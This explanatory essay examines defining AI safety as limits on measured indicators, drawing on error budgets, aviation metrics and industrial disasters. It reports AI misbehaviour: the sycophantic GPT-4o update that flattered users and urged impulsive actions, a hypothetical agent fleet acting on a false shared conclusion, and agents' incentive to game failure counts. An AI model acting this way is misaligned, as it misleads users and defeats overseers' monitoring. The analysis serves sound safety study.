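# Defining AI safety as limits on measured indicators, and what such a definition misses

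## Service targets, error budgets and aviation's safety indicators

Engineers who run large online services choose a few measurements, such as the share of requests that fail, set a limit for each one, and call the service reliable as long as the measurements stay within the limits. Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) propose defining the safety of an AI system in the same way. They would list the harms that matter, measure how often they happen, and call the system safe while the rates stay within agreed levels. Two older practices already work this way. Site reliability engineering, which began at Google in 2003 with a team of seven engineers, has the most developed vocabulary for this approach. Civil aviation uses a similar approach where lives are at stake.

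### Indicators, targets, agreements and windows

An indicator is a measured quantity that people use to judge a system. Reliability engineers call it a service level indicator, or SLI. It can be almost any number, but in Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of the workbook that followed the company's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, the engineers recommend one form wherever it fits:

indicator = good events ÷ total events

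On this scale, 0% means nothing works and 100% means nothing is broken. A "good event" might be a web request that succeeds or a search that returns results within a tenth of a second.

A target, which engineers call a service level objective (SLO), is the value that the indicator must meet over a stated period. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the original book, presents it as an inequality in which the indicator must stay below an upper limit or between a lower and an upper one. A success rate has a lower limit, such as 99.9%. A breach occurs when the indicator crosses its limit.

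A service target becomes part of a service level agreement (SLA) when a provider puts it into a contract with a consequence for missing it, usually a partial refund. *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my*, by the Google engineers Ross and Rensin (2017), describes an imaginary search service for Shakespeare's works that charges a customer $10,000 a month. If fewer than 99% of queries succeed in a month, the provider refunds $2,000; below 80%, it refunds $5,000. Providers normally promise less in the contract than they aim for internally, say 99.9% against 99.95%, which gives them room to fix a problem before customers can claim for it. A service that achieved 99.92% would miss the internal target but still meet the contract. Many services have targets but no SLA. Google has no such agreement with the public for its search engine, though an outage still damages its reputation and reduces its advertising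 revenue.

The window is the period over which engineers average the indicator, and a target has no definite meaning without one. A service that goes down for an hour scores 0% over that hour and 99.86% over 30 days. Calendar windows, such as a month or a quarter, restart on a fixed date and suit business planning. Rolling windows always cover the most recent period. Google's engineers think rolling windows are closer to what users experience, since a customer who suffers a large outage on the last day of a month still remembers it when the next month begins. They suggest four weeks as a general-purpose length. A window of whole weeks always contains the same number of weekends, so the score does not shift because of a change in the number of quiet days.

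### The error budget

Any target short of 100% permits some failure. The error budget is the amount it permits. Google's *Introduction* to the original book defines it as one minus the target. To turn that fraction into something engineers can count, they multiply it by the size of the window:

error budget = (1 − target) × (number of events, or length of time, in the window)

A target of 99.9% over 30 days gives a budget of 43.2 minutes of downtime, which is 0.1% of the 43,200 minutes in the window. Google usually counts requests instead of minutes, because a service that runs in many places around the world is almost never down everywhere at once. With 3 million requests in the window, the same target allows 3,000 failures, so an outage that causes 1,500 failures uses half the budget.

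An error budget adds up failures without regard to how they are spread over time. Google's engineers acknowledge in a footnote that this doesn't match users' experience. One four-hour outage a month would probably annoy fewer people than four one-hour outages, and a constant error rate of 0.5% would probably annoy the most, but the budget treats all three alike.

Google adopted the error budget to resolve a conflict between developers and operations staff. Companies tend to reward developers for releasing features quickly and operations staff for keeping the service up. These goals conflict because, according to Google, roughly 70% of outages are due to changes in a live system. In the older arrangement that the book describes, operations staff held launch reviews with ever longer checklists, and developers began calling their launches something else to avoid the reviews.

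Google's *Embracing Risk* describes using an error budget to settle arguments between developers and reliability engineers over releases. Product managers set a reliability target for the quarter, and a neutral monitoring system measures what the service achieved. The difference between the two is the remaining budget, and developers may release while any is left. If a service must answer 99.999% of its queries and a fault causes 0.0002% to fail, that fault has used 20% of the quarter's budget. Once the budget runs out, releases stop or slow down while engineers work on stability, under terms that each team sets in an error budget policy. Developers who see the budget running low have a reason to test more, because their own next launch is at risk. Both groups can then treat outages as an expected part of innovation that they manage together, rather than as a disgrace.

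The arrangement works only if the reliability team has real authority to halt a launch. The target can also change, since a team that cannot release enough may choose to loosen it, which enlarges the budget. Google's engineers say that the right target depends on the product and its users and is not a technical question. That is sensible for a web service, but it means that staying within the budget shows that the service met a target set by a business decision. How reassuring that is depends on who made the decision and what they stood to lose.

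### Why 100% is usually the wrong target

Perfection might seem the natural aim. Google's engineers call it the wrong one for "basically everything", and they have several reasons.

No service can be 100% reliable, because there is always some chance that all its spare components fail together. Users could not detect perfect reliability either, because their requests pass through home networks, phones and internet providers that also fail. Google measured the background error rate of providers at between 0.01% and 1%. Somebody whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell a service that is 99.99% reliable from one that is 99.999% reliable. Each further improvement may also cost a hundred times as much as the one before. Google gives the example of a service with $1 million in revenue, where every request is worth the same. Moving from 99.9% to 99.99% raises availability by 0.09 percentage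 points, which is worth $900. If the improvement costs more than that, it is not worth making.

Most outages follow from changes, so a team that somehow reached 100% availability could keep it only by never changing the service again, even to add security patches or new features. A team with a 100% target also has no room to plan, because every failure is a breach that demands a response.

Google's engineers also treat the target as a maximum, because people build on the reliability they get, whatever the provider has promised. When Chubby, an internal Google system, proved too reliable, its operators introduced planned outages so that other teams would not assume it was always available. Ross and Rensin describe a similar exercise with a set of test servers that colleagues had quietly begun to use for important services. The owners now block most of the traffic for a few hours each quarter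 to see who complains.

The case against a 100% reliability target is strong for web services but may not extend to other products. The engineers who make it name two exceptions themselves, pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. A pacemaker's parts can fail too, so if 100% were the wrong target for a search engine because perfection is impossible, it would also be wrong for a pacemaker. The case must therefore rest on the arguments about cost and noise, which depend on the product. A pacemaker has no unreliable home network between it and the heart to hide a failure, and no new feature compensates a patient for a missed beat. It would also be unacceptable to disable a car's brakes for an hour each quarter to keep drivers from depending on them.

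### What the reliability engineers say about safety-critical systems

Google's books contain little about safety. Its engineers write that in safety-critical systems the tolerance for risk is typically part of the basic definition of the product, whereas for most of their own services somebody has to work it out. They also give an example from ordinary software where counting failures is the wrong approach. A contacts application may sometimes fail to display a profile picture, or it may show one user's private contacts to another, and a simple count of errors could weight the two equally. Engineers would fix the missing pictures promptly with the service still running. For the leaked contacts, they consider it appropriate to take the whole service down, which uses a great deal of the availability budget to prevent further loss of privacy.

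Google's *Lessons Learned from Other Industries* draws on interviews with employees who had previously worked in fields such as nuclear power, military aviation, emergency telephone systems and laser eye surgery. It concludes that Google can use error budgets to take calculated risks because lives are not directly at stake in most of its products, but that a conservative approach is right where a failure could injure or kill, as in nuclear power, aviation or medicine.

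Dangerous industries also use numerical reliability targets. The chapter describes the nuclear industry as having zero tolerance for failure, but it also lists standards for nuclear, military-aircraft and railway-signalling software that grade systems by the reliability they need, on a scale of four "safety integrity levels". These fields accept that some probability of failure remains, but they do not treat it as an allowance to use up. Chemical and manufacturing firms also investigate near misses, in which a serious injury could have happened but did not. A budget of harms would not count these events. Google's reliability engineers have since turned to hazard analysis, which looks for dangerous conditions before any failure occurs.

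### Aviation's definitions

Civil aviation has a system much like Google's, but with different names. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for international flight, publishes its safety management requirements in Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018), the fourth edition of Doc 9859, explains how to apply those requirements and defines the terms below, several of which come from the Annex.

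| ICAO term | Meaning | Nearest term at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The state in which the risks of aviation are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level" | None |
| Safety performance | The safety achievement of a country or a service provider, "as defined by its safety performance targets and safety performance indicators" | Reliability |
| Safety performance indicator | A data-based parameter for monitoring and assessing safety performance | Indicator (SLI) |
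| Safety performance target | The intended value of an indicator over a given period, in line with the organization's safety objectives | Target (SLO) |
| Acceptable level of safety performance | The level that a country's authorities agree its civil aviation system should achieve, expressed in indicators and targets | A set of targets |
| Trigger | A value of an indicator that sets off a required action | An exhausted error budget |

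The second row is a close match. Google's engineers use "reliability" for a service's performance across all its indicators, and ICAO's 2018 wording similarly defines safety performance by indicators and targets. Aviation therefore provides a precedent for defining something by measured limits in a field where failures kill.

But the precedent is for safety performance, which ICAO defines separately from safety. ICAO defines safety in terms of risk, and its manual explains safety risk as the predicted probability and severity of a hazard's possible consequences. That prediction is about future flights, whereas indicators mostly record what has already happened. An airline could meet all its targets while carrying a risk that none of its indicators tracks. Under these definitions, its safety performance would be good but its safety would be poor.

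Until 26 November 2026, ICAO's Annex 19 required each country to establish an acceptable level of safety performance. *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) removed the requirement because countries had found such a level difficult to set. Countries must now establish indicators, supported by qualitative assessment as needed, and targets "where appropriate". The amended definition of safety performance refers to a measurable effect, and an indicator is now defined as a metric used, among other things, to track progress towards a safety objective. ICAO expects implementation to take two to five years, partly because it is hard to establish meaningful indicators backed by data.

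Aviation still defines safety by an acceptable level of risk, but a country no longer has to express such a level for its whole aviation system in indicators and targets. The amendment calls for indicators in more places than before, so dropping this requirement was not a rejection of measurement. The change is a sign of how hard it is to sum up the safety of a large system in one agreed level, even for authorities with long experience of collecting safety data.

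### Definition, evidence and trigger

People use limits for three different purposes, and an objection that rules out one use may not affect the others. Suppose an airport authority sets a limit of two runway excursions (cases where an aircraft runs off the runway) a year.

The authority might intend the limit as a definition of safety, so that any airport with two or fewer excursions counts as safe. Nobody could then discover that an airport with one excursion had been dangerous all along. A critic could only argue that the authority chose a bad definition. It makes sense for service level agreements to work this way, because the refund then depends on whether the service met the number in the contract, which both parties can check, rather than on how customers felt.

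The limit might instead serve as evidence. A low count then suggests that a serious accident at this airport is unlikely, but that inference can fail. If the airport handles few flights, a year with one excursion is weak support for any conclusion. Google's engineers also treat their own targets as evidence. They care about whether users are happy, which they cannot measure precisely, so they compare the indicator with other signs. When they plotted daily support tickets against daily losses from the error budget, the two rose and fell together, with a couple of exceptions. On one day the service lost 10% of its budget and drew only 5 tickets. On another it drew 40 tickets and lost nothing, which may mean that users had met a problem the indicator did not capture. This check is possible because complaints come in every day, whereas evidence about rare accidents accumulates far more slowly.

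The limit might also be a trigger, so that a third excursion sends inspectors to the airport. A trigger has to come early enough for action to help and seldom enough that people still take it seriously, but it doesn't have to mark the border between safe and unsafe. An indicator can therefore be a good reason to send an inspector even if it would be a poor definition of safety and is only middling evidence of it. Google's engineers describe a loop in which they measure the indicator, compare it with the target, decide what would bring it back, and do that. If response times are climbing and will miss the target within hours, the team can add servers before any breach occurs. ICAO likewise presents triggers as early warnings, and Annex 19 does not require one for every indicator.

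One limit can serve all three purposes at once. When a service exhausts its error budget, it has missed its target by definition, its users are probably unhappy, and its developers stop releasing. Confusing these purposes matters little for most of Google's products, because the result is a delayed launch or some irritated customers. It matters more for dangerous systems. An organization may adopt a limit as a trigger, later cite the absence of breaches as evidence that its system is safe, and finally treat staying under the limit as what "safe" means, making a stronger claim each time from the same measurements.

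## How AI safety is written as limits on indicators

The view that an AI system is safe as long as it stays within agreed limits fits on one line. It needs a window W and a list of n indicators, each arranged so that a higher value is worse. If mᵢ(W) is the value of indicator number i over the window, and τᵢ (the Greek letter tau) is its limit, then:

the system is safe over W if and only if mᵢ(W) ≤ τᵢ for every i from 1 to n

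Suppose a bank tracks two indicators for a customer-service assistant over 28 days. One is the share of replies that reveal another customer's data, with a limit of one in a million. The other is the share that give seriously wrong advice about debt, with a limit of one in 100,000. If the assistant sends 10 million replies in that time, it counts as safe with up to 10 leaks and 100 pieces of seriously wrong advice. An eleventh leak would make it count as unsafe even if all its advice was sound, because a good score on one indicator cannot make up for a bad score on another. The bank could also set the limit on leaks to zero, so that a single leak would make the assistant count as unsafe.

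*AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) introduces a contract language that comes close to this form. It is for AI agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Each objective in a contract compares a metric with a threshold, and the drafters choose the window of measurements and how to combine them, such as by taking an average or a median. The sample contract requires the agent to begin replying within one second, on average, over the last ten messages. The language can also express drift, by subtracting one window's average from the next window's, and it attaches an uncertainty value to each metric because a model may respond differently to the same input. But Jouneaux and Cabot note that researchers have not agreed on which qualities of AI software to measure.

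### Budgets that control what an agent may do

Several proposals from 2026 give AI agents an error budget. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, apply one to companies that run more agents than people can inspect. Their budget B is the one reliability engineers use, with decisions in place of requests:

B = (1 − SLO) × number of decisions

With a target of 99.9% and 200,000 decisions a month, the agents may make 200 failures. These include actions based on something the model made up, actions outside an agent's assigned scope, breaches of policy and cost overruns, as well as ordinary faults. The remaining budget then determines how much the agents may do without a person's approval:

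autonomy at time t = g(remaining budget at time t)

Here g is any function that never falls as the remaining budget grows. The company gives its agents more freedom while plenty of budget remains, sends more of their decisions to human reviewers as the budget shrinks, and stops all expansion when it runs out. Google's error budget delays developers' launches, whereas this one restrains the agents. Telukunta and colleagues do not specify the shape of g, so each company has to decide how much freedom an agent keeps once the budget is gone.

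All failures count against a single budget. A month with 190 cost overruns and a month with 190 policy breaches both leave room for 10 more failures, and the agents keep the same freedom in both. Under the formal definition, CASE has one indicator, where a cautious company might want four.

Telukunta and colleagues place the budget in one of four layers of control, and their account of the other layers explains why the budget alone is not enough. If monitoring does not expose the part of an agent's state that is drifting, nobody can detect the drift. Among agents that share memory, chains of errors can grow longer while the averages still look healthy. In a hypothetical case they describe, one agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and writes its conclusion to the shared memory. Other agents act on it by locking accounts and quarantining devices, and the fleet uses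 up its budget while the dashboards show every agent as healthy. Telukunta and colleagues also scored 35 public deployments, and all of them fell in the lowest band of their maturity scale, so few companies seem ready for such controls.

Other proposals check the error budget before an agent acts. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which concerns agents that manage networks and online services, one condition for allowing an action is that the error budget will still be at or above a set minimum afterwards. This could prevent a damaging mistake that CASE would only register later, but it depends on a good forecast of the action's effects.

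*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes the autonomy of software-writing agents as "a budgeted privilege". An agent may operate only within three budgets, for money, risk and human attention. To choose among plans, however, the paper scores each plan by its expected value minus weighted amounts for its cost, its expected losses from failure and the human attention it needs. Under that formula alone, a high enough expected value could outweigh any expected loss, whereas a fixed limit on losses would rule out any plan that exceeded it.

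Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, refuse to pool safety with other qualities. They tested 15 models and scored the safety of each as:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

Severity is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. The safety score is left out of the overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. Instead, a hard constraint rules out any worsening in safety. The safety score still combines frequency with severity, so an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99 (1 − 0.01 × 1), the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% (1 − 0.04 × 0.25).

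### A failure budget for each kind of use

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, argues that a model should not have one failure budget for everything it does, because the same model may help one firm decide on loans and another search its own files. The budget depends on the use:

| Risk class | Examples | Most weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | Credit decisions, medical triage, legal filings | 1.0 |
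| Customer-facing | Customer-service chatbots, help with insurance claims | 5.0 |
| Internal productivity | Internal search, document summaries | 20.0 |
| Experimental | Prototypes, research assistants | 100.0 |

A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. The share of the budget used is the weighted number of failures per 1,000 requests, divided by the limit. The system is "healthy" if it has used less than 50% of its budget, "elevated" from 50% to 80%, "warning" from 80% to 100%, and in breach above 100%.

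One of Bajaj's examples is a credit-decision assistant that handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical failure and one high-severity failure. Their weights add up to 5, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests, which is 5% of the budget under the paper's own formula. That makes the system "healthy", but the paper mistakenly gives 50% and labels it "warning". The budget is loose even though this is the strictest class. At this volume it allows 100 weighted failures a month, so the assistant could make 33 critical errors about people's credit without breaching it.

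The formula also counts only observed failures. Bajaj collected 36 incidents from court records, regulators' filings, company reports and other public sources, and classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning no alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The share may differ for AI failures in general, because serious failures are more likely to reach such records. A silent failure uses none of the budget until somebody finds it, so a system with many of them could look healthy for months.

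### A risk score of 0.18 against a limit of 0.25

Limits also appear in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates statistical reasoning in such an argument with the example of a new system for analysing an organization's processes. The organization accepts a risk score of up to 0.25. The system's score, based on testing and field data, is 0.18, so it is acceptable for deployment.

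The example does not give a unit for the score or a margin of error. A score of 0.18 is under the limit of 0.25 whether it is the yearly probability of a minor billing mistake, which few people would object to, or of a death, which hardly anyone would accept. If the estimate could be off by 0.1 in either direction, the true score could be 0.28, which is over the limit.

Lee and colleagues ask for more than this elsewhere in the paper. Their template for a system that must meet several thresholds requires a method, declared in advance, for combining the results, an account of the uncertainty, and a justification for how the thresholds are ranked. They describe the thresholds as proxies that may be incomplete or may conflict. On that view, meeting the thresholds is evidence of safety, but someone still has to argue that the evidence is good enough.

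### Where safety ends, according to Google's Gemini staff

In *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, an episode of Google's podcast on reliability engineering, the hosts ask two people who work on the safety of Google's Gemini AI models what "safe" means. Barnes, a product manager, divides safety into two parts. The first is product policies on content the models should not generate, such as instructions for building bombs. The second is "frontier safety", which concerns severe misuse such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Google covers this second part in a published framework.

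Tiengo Ferreira, a technical lead, could tell safety work from quality work in an earlier job on search ranking. He finds the boundary much harder to draw for a general-purpose model, which people can ask for anything, and says the definition of safety has become "very squishy and a continuum". He asks whether a sycophantic model, one that flatters its users or agrees with them too readily, has a safety problem or a quality problem, but does not settle the question. The answer can depend on the customer. A detailed description of a medical procedure may be right for a hospital and wrong for a company whose games attract children, so the same reply would count as a success on one indicator and a failure on another.

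The two also describe limits on what they can see in production. User ratings and social media posts give only a partial view of what people experience, and long conversations are hard to interpret even from the logs. Barnes does recommend watching the rate at which safety filters block content. If it jumps from 5% to 10%, something has probably changed. The rate is therefore a useful trigger, but it doesn't show whether the model has become more dangerous, its users have started asking for different things, or the filter has gone wrong.

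Todd Underwood, who was leading reliability at the AI company Anthropic when he recorded Google's *The One With AI and Todd Underwood*, holds that reliability engineers for machine learning can have only one target, the quality of a model's results. A payment system that marks every transaction as fraud may be running perfectly, but it is no more useful than one that is down. He includes safety checks in this target because a faulty check on live conversations could shut all of them off. He also expects the worrying failures to be subtle, such as a model that is dangerous only for a very small group of people in odd circumstances. A target for overall quality could easily miss such a failure.

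### The case for the definition

If the boundary of safety is this vague, that may be a reason to write limits down. The exact legal limit on drivers' blood alcohol is somewhat arbitrary, but the police still need one. People who disagree about what safety is can at least agree on whether a system met a limit. For instance, anyone with the formula and the figures can find the mistake in Bajaj's credit example, while nobody could check a statement that the assistant was "reasonably safe" in the same way.

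Limits also let people compare versions of a system, or compare a system with whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues studied a pilot in which an AI model replaced one of two human reviewers of government tenders. They had no correct answers to check the reviews against, so they measured how often the two reviewers were inconsistent. On 200 synthetic cases, the rate was 2.8% for a human paired with the AI and 3.0% for two humans, against a limit of 5%. The difference is less than one case in 200 and doesn't show that the AI is better. The measure gives officials a common scale for judging the new arrangement against the old one, but two reviewers can agree and both be wrong.

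The definition also makes trade-offs explicit. Any deployed system carries some risk, and people who never state a limit still accept that risk without saying how much. By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Critics can also dispute a written limit. Bajaj published numbers that imply 33 critical credit errors a month, so critics can object that this is far too many.

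Finally, people have to decide what is acceptable before they can write a limit. Bajaj wants legal, compliance, product and engineering staff to agree on the acceptable failure rate for a use before anyone selects a model, but thinks this conversation rarely happens and teams argue about benchmark scores instead. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues similarly that Google's error budget works largely because an organization's leaders commit in advance to protecting its reputation for reliability when the pressure to ship is strong. The paper disputes Google's claim that the budget removes politics from the negotiation, and argues that it moves the politics elsewhere and makes it formal. That could be an advantage for safety, since a dispute over a written limit is easier to see than a dispute over each launch.

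*Unsafe at any AUC* also objects to borrowing from reliability engineering at all, because that discipline accepts "the right amount" of failure, while safety work aims to avoid defined losses entirely. Defenders of the definition can reply that it lets an organization set the limit for any loss at zero. This answers only part of the objection, because a system that has caused no deaths this month meets a limit of zero deaths but may still be capable of causing one tomorrow.

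### Safety as the prevention of harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) instead propose defining AI safety by harm, as the field of research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. The field includes social harms, such as bias and loss of privacy, on the same terms as catastrophes. Their definition covers which research belongs to the field, not when a particular system is safe, so it does not compete directly with limits on indicators. But it provides a standard for judging those limits, because they are only worth having if they help to reduce harm.

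Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which uses methods for identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood. That definition would exclude research that aims to reduce harm in other ways, such as philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, or proposals to license the training of large models. Similarly, an organization that equated safety with its indicators would have little reason to fund work that could not change any of them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not dismiss measurement, however, and observe in a footnote that AI safety researchers generally assume people can measure whether a harmful outcome has occurred, given enough information.

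The two approaches lead to different conclusions when someone changes the list of indicators. Under the formal definition, adding an indicator can make a safe system unsafe, but never the reverse. If the bank starts tracking whether its assistant encourages gambling, and finds that it does so more often than the new limit allows, the assistant goes from "safe" to "unsafe" even though its behaviour hasn't changed and the bank can now fix the problem. The bank could also make the assistant "safe" again by dropping the indicator or raising its limit. Someone who thinks of safety as preventing harm would see the discovery as progress and would object that dropping the indicator only hides the problem.

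### When limits would bound harm

Limits on indicators do put a ceiling on harm under certain conditions. Let N be the number of replies or decisions in the window, and let cᵢ be the most harm that one failure of type i can do. If the indicators are failure rates, all of them are within their limits, and every harm comes from a failure that one of them counts, then:

total harm ≤ N × (c₁τ₁ + c₂τ₂ + … + cₙτₙ)

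With the bank's original two indicators, if a leak costs a customer at most $5,000 and a piece of bad advice at most $2,000, then 10 leaks and 100 pieces of bad advice cost customers at most $250,000 in the window. Whether a real set of limits gives people this kind of protection depends on six conditions:

- The indicator must track the harm. If half the leaks go unnoticed, the bank can record 10 while its customers suffer 20.
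- The average must not hide anyone. The ceiling applies to the total, and all 100 pieces of bad advice could go to customers who write in the same minority language.
- The limit must be tolerable and somebody must enforce it. The customers who would bear the $250,000 may not have agreed to it, and the ceiling does not hold if the bank leaves the assistant running after a breach.
- People must be able to estimate rare events. A disaster that happens once in a thousand windows will probably be absent from the one they measured. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can quantify the novel and unpredictable failures of AI systems in the way that reliability engineers quantify theirs, which also makes it hard to say what level of risk is tolerable.
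- The indicators must cover every route to harm. The formula adds up only the harms on the list, so encouragement to gamble contributed nothing to the bank's total until the bank began to measure it.
- The measurement must survive pressure. Once a team's launch or an agent's freedom depends on a low count, both have a reason to lower the count, and the easiest way to do that may leave the harm as it was.

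## Choosing what to measure

Limits on indicators protect people only if the indicators track the harm. People can rarely count a harm directly, so they build an indicator in four steps. They name the harm, choose an observable event to stand for it, decide how to detect that event, and count the detections. Each step can add an error, and later steps seldom correct it. Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that answers questions about medicines:

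| Step | The company's choice | An error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | Poisoning from an excessive dose | Some users fall ill because the assistant persuades them to stop taking a medicine |
| Choose an observable event | A reply that recommends more than the official maximum dose | An ordinary dose can poison a user with kidney disease |
| Detect the event | Software that searches replies for doses | The software misses doses given in tablets and flags replies that warn against a dose |
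| Count it | Bad replies ÷ all replies | One conversation that repeats a bad dose ten times counts as ten failures |

The company could carry out every step competently and still report a low rate while users are being poisoned. Companies also tend to choose events that are common and easy to count, and these may have little to do with the worst harms.

### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion and fire at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board urged BP to commission an independent review. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, James A. Baker III, examined how BP oversaw safety at its five US refineries. It was not asked to find the cause of the explosion, so its findings are about how BP judged safety.

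The panel distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety covers leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once, including the plant's neighbours. BP judged process safety mainly by injury rates, such as recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked (about a year's work for 100 people). These rates were improving, and BP mistakenly took this to mean that process safety was acceptable.

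Almost all the injuries in such an injury rate come from routine accidents, so it contains little information about explosions. The drum that vented flammable material on the day of the disaster had vented serious amounts four times since 1995. Each time, a vapour cloud formed at ground level but did not ignite. A cloud that drifts away usually injures nobody and so doesn't change the injury rate.

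Injuries drew attention away from process safety partly because US law required employers to record them, while the industry had no agreed measure of process safety. Injuries are also frequent enough for managers to see whether their work is reducing them. Suppose a refinery has 20 injuries a year and, on average, one explosion every 50 years. If managers halve the injuries, the figures will probably show it within a year or two. If the risk of an explosion doubles, the chance of a year without one falls only from 98% to 96%, so the record will probably look the same.

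BP's 2005 safety report for its refining business tracked eight measures, four on injuries or driving and four on the environment. The business plans for its Texas City refinery included projects to reduce injuries but none to reduce process risks systematically. The federal workplace safety regulator had a similar bias. In Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, CSB investigator Don Holmstrom says the regulator concentrated on sites with high injury rates, which reduced attention to rarer catastrophes.

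Relying on a poor indicator was only part of BP's problem. It also failed to act on a better one, the number of losses of containment, in which oil, gas or another substance escapes from the equipment meant to hold it. Texas City reported 399 of these in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. Fuller reporting might explain part of the rise, but an increase of 52% in two years called for an investigation. After three incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, BP had told the British safety regulator that injury rates could "provide a false sense of security". In 2003 its safety staff told a board committee that they would monitor losses of containment and overdue inspections, but their next annual report to the committee left out both figures.

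The number of overdue inspections can depend heavily on the unit of counting. In 2005 BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, had 250 piping systems overdue for inspection, or 51,870 overdue inspections counting each point where staff measure the thickness of a pipe wall. Some refineries counted systems and others counted points, which made their figures difficult to compare. The Cherry Point refinery reported almost no overdue inspections of any kind, yet the panel's consultants found several vessels and numerous pipes there that were overdue.

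### The leakage indicator at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and corroded more than six inches of steel. At that spot, only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the reactor's pressurized water, and engineers had not designed it to do so. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

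Two years earlier, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had begun rating plants partly by colour-coded performance indicators, of which green was the best rating. One indicator measured leaks of cooling water from sources the operator had not identified. At Davis-Besse, the green band ended at 0.5 gallons a minute, half the limit in the plant's technical specifications. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the plant did not exceed that value while the rating system was in force.

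Unidentified leakage stayed between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons a minute from May 1999 until February 2002. It had reached 0.8 earlier in 1999, before the rating system existed. Under the later rules, that reading would have led to an extra inspection, which might have found the problem. But the high reading came mainly from a temporary change to some valve pipework, and leakage fell once the operator reversed it.

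A stricter limit on leakage might not have helped. Tests had indicated that leaking coolant could corrode the steel by about four inches a year, even when the leak was too small for existing detection systems to measure directly. The damage depended on where the water went and whether the acid in it stayed liquid, but the indicator only recorded how much water escaped.

There was plenty of other evidence of a leak, but none of it counted towards the indicator. Boric acid kept clogging the air coolers around the reactor, and staff cleaned them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999, then 11 more times by February 2002. Filters in the radiation monitors normally lasted a month but sometimes needed replacing every day. In 1999 a laboratory found fine particles of iron oxide on them and concluded that a very small steam leak had probably produced them. The operator brought in four air-filtration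 units to remove the particles and moved the monitors' sampling points. It dealt with the clogging without finding the leak, and moving the sampling points may have made the monitors worse at detecting one.

The evidence also lost detail as people passed it on. In 2000 the plant's staff reported about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits on the reactor lid and attached photographs. The colour was a sign of corrosion. An NRC inspector based at the plant knew about deposits on the lid but remembered them as white and insignificant, and did not tell his supervisor. The next year an NRC team used a list of short summaries to choose which of the plant's problem reports to examine. The summary of this report mentioned a boric acid leak but not the colour or quantity of the deposits, and the team did not select the report.

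The GAO found that the NRC had consistently considered the plant's owner a "good performer" in the years when the corrosion was probably growing, and had therefore inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. The good rating thus reduced the chance that anyone would discover the corrosion.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), and later explained how the update had passed its checks (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

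OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before release. These "generally looked good", including the ones that tested behaviour. It then ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the update while OpenAI tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and how they used the service. These users seemed to like the update. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although their testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy.

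OpenAI had to decide whether its testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had scored well. It released the update because users had responded well, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But no test in the release process tracked sycophantic replies. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply, but users can like flattery that isn't good for them. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra signal in training the update. The A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of data, so they were a poor independent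 check even if no one gamed the figures.

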